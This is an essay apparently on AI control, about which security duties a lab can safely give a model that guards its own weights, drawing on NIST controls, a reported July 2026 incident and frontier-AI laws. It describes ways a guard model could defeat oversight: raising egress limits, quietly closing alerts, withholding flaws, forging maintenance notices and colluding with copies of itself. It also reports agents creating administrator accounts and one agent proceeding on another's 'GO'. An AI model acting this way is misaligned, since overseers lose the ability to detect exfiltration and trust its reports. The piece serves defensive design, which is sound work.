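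These changes are substantial, and they apply whether or not a model is aligned. But neither company has published how fast data can leave its clusters or how many accounts still have standing access, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it would take to exfiltrate either company's weights.

### Who configures, patches and reads the limits

An egress limit slows a transfer automatically, but people or models decide how to set it. Raising the limit from 1 megabyte a second to 1 gigabyte a second would cut the transfer time from 11.6 days to 17 minutes. A guard that configures the network could make that change, or add an exception that looks like routine maintenance. If the limit is built into hardware, as RAND's SL4 requires, the guard may be unable to change it remotely.

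Limits also need patching, and both companies use their own models to look for weaknesses in their defences. If a model acting as guard found a flaw in an egress limit and did not report it, the flaw would remain while everyone else believed the limit was sound.

Finally, someone has to act on the alarm. An egress limit mainly slows a transfer, so its value depends on how likely the lab is to notice the transfer before it finishes. Suppose staff have a 20% chance of noticing it each day. A transfer lasting 11.6 days would go unnoticed about 8% of the time, and one lasting 28 hours about 77% of the time. If a guard reads the alerts and deliberately closes the relevant ones, the chance of detection is zero, and the transfer succeeds however long it takes. A log that only the guard reads has the same problem.

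OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists among its lessons that security controls must be robust and independent of one another. An egress limit, an approval system and a log archive have a common point of failure if one model maintains all three, even though they work in different ways. A lab therefore also has to control who may change them.

People can test these limits directly, which is an advantage over a model's code review. An engineer can try to send 100 gigabytes of meaningless data out of a cluster and time how long it takes. She can request access to dummy weights without a second approval, or try to delete a record from the archive. Such tests cannot find every flaw, but they do not require her to trust anything the model says.

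### A model that stays inside the network

An egress limit would not stop a rogue internal deployment, because the weights never leave the developer's network. Inference verification would not help either, because the responses could all be genuine outputs of the model.

A chip that decrypts weights only for listed machines would make it harder for a model to start a copy of itself on spare hardware. A lab could also require two people to approve large computing jobs, and compare the approved jobs with what its processors are running. A rogue copy of a frontier model needs many processors, which a lab has reason to track anyway because they are expensive.

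However, these measures would do little against a model that used stolen credentials to open more sessions on servers where the lab already runs it. The weights would be on approved machines, the chip would already have decrypted them, and the processors would be running their usual workload. The main trace might be activity that nobody had requested, and someone would have to judge whether it was legitimate.

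## Which security duties should not go to the same model

A lab that cannot be sure of its model's loyalty can still use the model for a good deal of security work, because duties differ in how much harm a bad decision can do. Engineers can test a poor patch and discard it, but if the model raises an egress limit at the wrong moment, the weights may be gone within hours. A lab can use four questions to separate most of the duties it can delegate from those it should keep.

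- Can someone check the work without relying on the model?
- Can the lab undo a mistake?
- Does the duty give the model power over other safeguards?
- Is the model itself, or another instance of it, the subject of the decision?

### How the four tests work

An engineer can confirm a flaw that the model reports by reproducing it, but a review that reports no flaws does not show whether the model withheld one. To check for omissions, the lab needs other evidence, such as a different reviewer's findings.

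The lab's ability to undo a mistake depends partly on finding everything the mistake led to. Staff can restart a paused process or reopen a closed alert if the records survive. But nobody can take back copied weights, and a stolen key works until the lab replaces it. During the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created. If they had missed one, agents could have used it to get back in.

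Some duties matter mainly because they give power over other safeguards. A model that administers the logs can hide the misuse of every other power, and one that sets the egress limit determines how much time the lab has to notice a transfer.

A lab may not know at the start of an investigation whether its own model is the subject. On July 17, after Hugging Face disclosed a breach by an unknown attacker, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might have been responsible. A lab therefore has to keep checking whether its model is the subject as evidence comes in, and stop using the guard model on the investigation if it is.

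Some of these tests should count more than others. If a mistake would be irreversible, or the duty gives power over another safeguard, the model should generally not make the decision. If the duty involves judging the model itself, the model can supply evidence, but its conclusion should not settle the matter. If the only difficulty is that omissions are hard to detect, the lab can use the model alongside other checkers. This ordering is a judgement about tradeoffs, and a lab with unusually good evidence about its model might reasonably relax it.

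A lab can often split a duty and give the model the safer part. For example, the model can comment on a change to its sandbox without being able to approve it.

### Separation of duties in NIST's standard

Security teams already apply similar rules to people. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes a control on separation of duties, AC-5. Under it, organisations document which duties need separating and set access rights to match. One of its examples is that staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. Someone who did both could grant themselves access and then delete the record of using it.

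Another control, AU-9, covers the protection of audit records. NIST notes that privileged users who are being audited may make the records unreliable by obstructing the audit or changing the records, and it offers several additional measures against this.

- Only some of the privileged users may manage the logs.
- Other users may read the logs but not change them.
- The organisation stores the records on a physically separate system.
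- Two people must approve moving or deleting records.

Both controls support the tests about power over other safeguards and about being the subject. However, AC-5 is meant to reduce the risk of wrongdoing "without collusion" by forcing a wrongdoer to find an accomplice. This is risky for a person, because a colleague may refuse or report the approach, but a model whose copies share its aims may already have accomplices.

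AC-5 also refers to dividing functions among "different individuals or roles". A lab could arguably comply with this wording by giving two instances of one model different accounts and instructions and calling these roles, even though the same weights would produce both decisions.

The July incident shows that approval from another instance may provide little protection. OpenAI describes an agent that planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but recognised that its task did not cover them, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although neither agent had authority to approve the action.

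In the same catalogue, NIST recommends redundant, independent filters for inspecting data that passes between networks with different security levels. It defines independence partly as using different code bases and supporting libraries. It also suggests storing audit records on a machine with a different operating system from the system being audited, so that one vulnerability does not expose both the system and its records. By the same reasoning, two guards with the same weights should count as one safeguard.

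NIST wrote these controls for people and software acting on their behalf, and they do not mention an AI model that guards itself. But one of them, least privilege, applies to such a guard unchanged. A user or process should have only the access its task requires, so a guard that sorts alerts does not need read access to the weights.

### The duties, sorted

The table below applies the four tests to twelve duties. "Inference" in the last column marks a conclusion drawn from the tests rather than a lab's existing practice or a standard's recommendation.

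| Duty | Role for the model | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Does the work, with checks | Engineers can reproduce what it reports, and another reviewer can search for what it leaves out | OpenAI and Anthropic already do this |
| Drafting patches | Does the work, with checks | People can test a patch before it goes live and withdraw it afterwards | OpenAI and Anthropic already do this |
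| Sorting alerts about human attackers | Does the work, with checks | People can recheck a sample and reopen closed alerts | OpenAI and Anthropic already do this |
| Reviewing changes to its sandboxes | Advises | It may find real flaws, but approving changes would let it loosen its own confinement | Inference |
| Investigating other instances of itself | Advises | It can follow their work, but shares their blind spots and perhaps their aims | Inference |
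| Granting access to weights | None | Nobody can recall a copy | Anthropic requires a second employee's approval; excluding the model is an inference |
| Holding keys | None | A key opens everything it protects, and a stolen one works until the lab replaces it | Inference |
| Changing egress limits | None | The change weakens another safeguard, and the weights could leave before anyone reverses it | OpenAI is adding controls to stop workloads changing their own network boundaries; including guards is an inference |
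| Editing or deleting logs | None | Every later investigation needs the records | NIST recommends limits for privileged users; excluding the model is an inference |
| Closing an inquiry into itself | None | The model is the subject, and its decision would end the search for evidence | Inference |
| Approving changes to its own monitor | None | The model is the subject, and the change could blind another safeguard | Inference |
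| Certifying its own safety | None | The model is the subject, and other decisions depend on the certificate | Inference |

Sorting alerts is the most questionable of the permitted duties. Staff can reopen an alert that the guard wrongly closed, but they can't undo a theft of the weights that happened in the meantime. Applied strictly, the tests would rule out this duty too. The argument for allowing it is mainly practical, since there are far too many alerts for people to read and most have nothing to do with weights.

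The lab also cannot tell in advance which alerts concern human attackers. Even when a person is responsible, a model trying to get its weights out might let the thief succeed. Dividing alerts by what is at risk therefore seems safer than dividing them by suspect. Alerts about weights, keys, egress limits, logs or the guard's own accounts would go to a different checker. Ordinary software could route each alert by the files and accounts it involves, so the guard would not choose which cases it received.

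A model's advice can become a decision if nobody examines it. For example, if engineers treat a model's failed attempt to break out of a sandbox as proof that the sandbox is secure, the model has in effect certified its own confinement.

Safety certification has the same problem. No lab appears to let a model formally sign off on its own safety, but people may sign a document based largely on the model's work. According to *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, companies use powerful unreleased models to analyse the results of safety tests. The people who sign should therefore obtain some important results without the model, for example by choosing transcripts at random and reading them themselves.

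### An alert about the guard

Suppose a lab's security software reports at 3:10 on a Sunday morning that a process is reading weight files, and the process belongs to an instance of the model guarding them. NIST recommends monitoring accounts for unusual use, including access outside a person's usual hours, because such use may reveal a rogue insider or an attack in progress.

The hour at which the weight files were accessed means little by itself, because the guard works all night. It is more useful to check whether anyone scheduled a job that required those files. A server may have restarted and begun loading the model, or an engineer may have asked the guard to check who can read the files. It is also possible that a human thief is using the guard's credentials, or that the guard is preparing to copy its own weights.

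If the same model sorts the alerts, one instance will review alerts triggered by another. The reviewing instance may find a maintenance notice, label the activity as expected, and close the alert without waking anyone. That could well be correct. But the lab's records could look exactly the same if the instance that triggered the alert wrote the notice to hide what it was doing, and the reviewing instance recognised this and let it pass.

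Under the division of duties in the table, the lab would handle the alert differently.

1. Routing software sees that the alert involves weights and a guard's account. It sends the alert to a queue that instances of the guard cannot read or close.
2. A fixed rule suspends the process, cancels its credentials and cuts off the machine's outgoing traffic. The contents of the machine's memory and disks stay in place as evidence.
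3. The system pages a person. A model with different weights begins to assemble a timeline, using read-only access to the records.
4. Investigators ask the guard why it was reading the files. If it names an engineer who requested the job, they phone the engineer.
5. Two people who have seen the original records decide whether to close the inquiry and whether the process may restart.

The guard still contributes in step 4, and its answer may save the investigators hours, but they rely on the engineer's confirmation rather than on that answer.

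If the automatic rule in step 2 failed, the egress limit would determine how much time people had to respond. With a limit of 1 megabyte a second, 3.6 gigabytes could leave in an hour. That is 0.36% of a 1-terabyte model, or 36% of the same model compressed 100 times. With a limit of 1 gigabyte a second, the whole uncompressed model could leave in about 17 minutes. A person who takes an hour to respond would be fast enough only under the lower limit, which is a strong reason not to let the guard change the limit.

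If investigators find that the guard model was trying to copy its weights, no other guard running those weights can be trusted, and the lab should probably stop using them all as guards. It would then lose the main reader of its alerts in the middle of an incident. A human attacker might even fake an alert about weight copying to cause this.

The lab therefore needs a replacement ready, perhaps an open-weight model of the kind Hugging Face used in July, and should measure in advance how much it misses. The replacement may not be able to handle the full workload, in which case the lab could pause its less important agents so that there are fewer alerts to read. NIST similarly allows a partial shutdown or a reduced mode of operation, instead of a full shutdown, when audit logging fails.

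If the investigation instead finds that a server restarted normally, the false alarm has wasted some computing time and kept someone up at night. The team can then add the restart to the list of scheduled jobs so it does not trigger the rule again. But a person should make that change, because a future attacker could imitate each exception.

### Whether people are too slow

The main objection to keeping these duties for people is that attacks now move too fast. The July agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters within hours, and a model with prior knowledge of a lab's network might be faster still. Since the attack, Hugging Face has improved its alerting, and a severe alert now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. But that person still has to wake up, log in and understand what is happening.

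NIST raises a similar concern in its catalogue, asking organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people's approval when public or environmental safety demands an immediate response. Requiring two people to agree before anyone could cut off a machine would help the attacker.

The objection is right about some actions, but most of the urgent ones stop something. Pausing a process, blocking a connection or cancelling a credential reduces what can run or leave, while granting access, raising a limit, adding a network route or restarting a process increases it. Mistakes of the second kind are more serious because they can lead to the loss of the weights, whereas a mistaken stop usually wastes time and money. A lab can therefore let any guard, classifier or employee stop a process immediately, but require a person to approve any action that lets more run or leave, and two people if it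 exposes the weights.

The guard model's power to stop things should not extend to the systems that monitor it or the people who can overrule it. If it shuts down the log archive, suspends another monitor, or locks the incident team out of its accounts, it also removes a safeguard.

The guard also cannot be the only party able to stop a model instance, because it could protect another instance by doing nothing. Fixed rules, other models and people must each be able to stop an instance without waiting for the guard to agree.

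A few emergencies require opening something quickly. Responders may need access to a system they do not normally use. NIST describes emergency accounts for this purpose, which can bypass the usual approval and which the system disables automatically after a set time. A lab could prepare such accounts for named employees before an incident. A flaw may also need an urgent patch. The lab can often disconnect the vulnerable service until people have checked the patch, but if customers depend on that service, the lab has to choose between an outage and a hasty review. Separating the power to stop things from the power to open them makes this choice rarer but does not remove it.

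### The cost of false stops

Automatic stops will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI warns customers that its monitoring may slow, pause or stop such work, including defensive security tasks, tasks with no obvious link to security, and long-running agent tasks. OpenAI says it will keep adjusting the safeguards to reduce these interruptions, but does not say how often they happen.

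The cost depends heavily on what share of the stops are justified. Suppose each false stop costs $10,000 in idle computers and staff time.

| Genuine attempts among the stops | False stops for each genuine one | Cost for each genuine attempt stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | About $1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | About $10 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 | About $1 billion |

The $10,000 figure is an assumption, and pausing a large training run could cost far more. RAND cited a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, a much older model. Paying $10 million to stop one escape attempt therefore seems reasonable, particularly as an escape could do harm well beyond the cost of training a replacement. A cost of $1 billion is harder to justify unless the lab expects that harm to be very large.

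The number of stops matters too, because people have to review them. OpenAI's coding monitor raised roughly seven moderate-severity alerts a day. If each took half an hour to investigate, the team would spend three to four hours a day on them. But the first stage of Anthropic's monitor flags 1% of sessions. If a lab stopped every session flagged at that rate, it would interrupt 100,000 out of 10 million.

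An automatic stop should depend on narrow and serious signals, such as an unscheduled process reading weight files. For weaker signals, the lab can let the work continue while another checker reviews it. The lab will miss some exfiltration attempts this way, but if it stops thousands of legitimate jobs, its staff will probably press for exceptions until the rule no longer protects much.

An attacker could also cause false stops on purpose. NIST notes that when a system locks an account after too many failed logins, the lockout is usually temporary, because otherwise anyone could keep the real user out by repeatedly entering wrong passwords. A lab should be wary of using temporary stops for processes that access weights. If a stop lifted automatically after an hour, a model would only have to wait for the process to restart without anyone's approval.

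### Who may stop or restart a run

OpenAI's new rules broadly fit this division between stopping and opening. Its 30-minute rule for severe alerts makes a pause the default when staff are unsure. OpenAI is also developing tools that can halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or task. It eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

Autonomous shutdown is less worrying than it may sound, because the shutdown is the only action it automates. Its reliability would depend on which model decides when to shut down, which OpenAI's post on the incident does not specify. If one instance of the guard model has to decide whether to shut down another, the conflict of interest remains, and it arises in the cases where shutdown matters most. A fixed rule or a model with different weights should also be able to trigger the shutdown, and the guard should not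 be able to edit the shutdown conditions.

OpenAI has said less about restarting. It promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Its technical report says a new protocol will settle who can make the most consequential decisions, such as isolating systems and approving their restoration. After the July incident, OpenAI let each workload return only under restrictions on its environment, network access and monitoring, and did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber evaluations to resume. A lab needs this caution when lifting restrictions, but the public documents do not say who gives the final approval.

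If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. If a developer is using the model through the API, the task stops instead. Asking the user is sensible for most customer work, but inside a lab the user might be another agent, or an employee who is used to clicking "continue". For anything near the weights, approval should come from someone who did not ask for the work.

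OpenAI also requires its chain-of-thought monitoring wherever models of Astra's class can use tools. A guard built on Astra would presumably be monitored under this rule, but the rule as OpenAI states it does not require the monitor to have different weights from the guard.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) governs how the company assesses and reports its models' risks. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, includes procedures for choosing the outside reviewers of its risk reports and giving them access. Since version 3.2 in April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request an outside review and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. These rules help prevent the model, and to some extent the company's management, from making the final judgment on whether the model is safe.

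*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says the February version of the policy also has a capability threshold for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities". Guarding its own weights seems to give a model such an opportunity. But after recognising that a model could commit sabotage, the lab still has to decide which powers to take away from it.

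### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, as quoted by Delaney and colleagues, requires signatories to protect against insider threats, including "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". A company that relied on a model to prevent that same model's exfiltration might struggle to show that it had met this requirement. But the provision does not say which duties a model may hold, and it binds only signatories. Other developers must show by other means that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

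Signatories must also tell the European AI Office how they use each model, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. This could reveal that a model works as a monitor, but it might not reveal that the model monitors copies of itself, because the wording refers to other models. Signatories must separately describe their security measures, so a regulator who read both descriptions could ask which model operates each measure.

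California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". This wording fits an agent that evades a monitor better than a monitor that deliberately withholds alerts, because the monitor is the oversight mechanism. A court or regulator would probably read it to cover both, but a company could write a framework that covers evasion thoroughly without considering who runs the monitor.

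New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text. Both laws largely let the company choose its safeguards. As Delaney and colleagues explain, a developer has to describe its measures and follow its own plan, but the plan doesn't have to meet a minimum standard. A company could presumably let a model guard its own weights if it permitted this in its framework and treated the risk as acceptable there.

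The companies must also report on risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Delaney and colleagues propose that these reports cover the model's means, motive and opportunity to misbehave. The part on opportunity would list the model's uses and permissions and the systems that monitor it, which should reveal a conflict of interest. They also want a company to submit an updated safety argument within 14 days if a change invalidates the old one. Giving a model control over logs or egress limits would be a good reason for such an update, even if the model had not changed.

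The proposal leaves out unintentional failures, such as a model writing faulty code because the task is too hard for it. That keeps the reports focused, but a company could follow the guide closely and still not report the blind spots its AI guard shares with the agents it watches. The proposal also points out that a misbehaving model might read the published report. Any lab with an AI guard may therefore need to redact details of how it checks the guard from the public version, though regulators should still see them.

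Audits, which Illinois is due to require from 2028, could test whether a company's practice matches its description. To find this conflict of interest, an auditor would have to list the safeguards around the weights and find out which model operates each one, who can overrule that model, and who can change its instructions. A company could start keeping such a list now, and would need one anyway to know which models to remove from guarding the weights after an alert like the one on Sunday morning.
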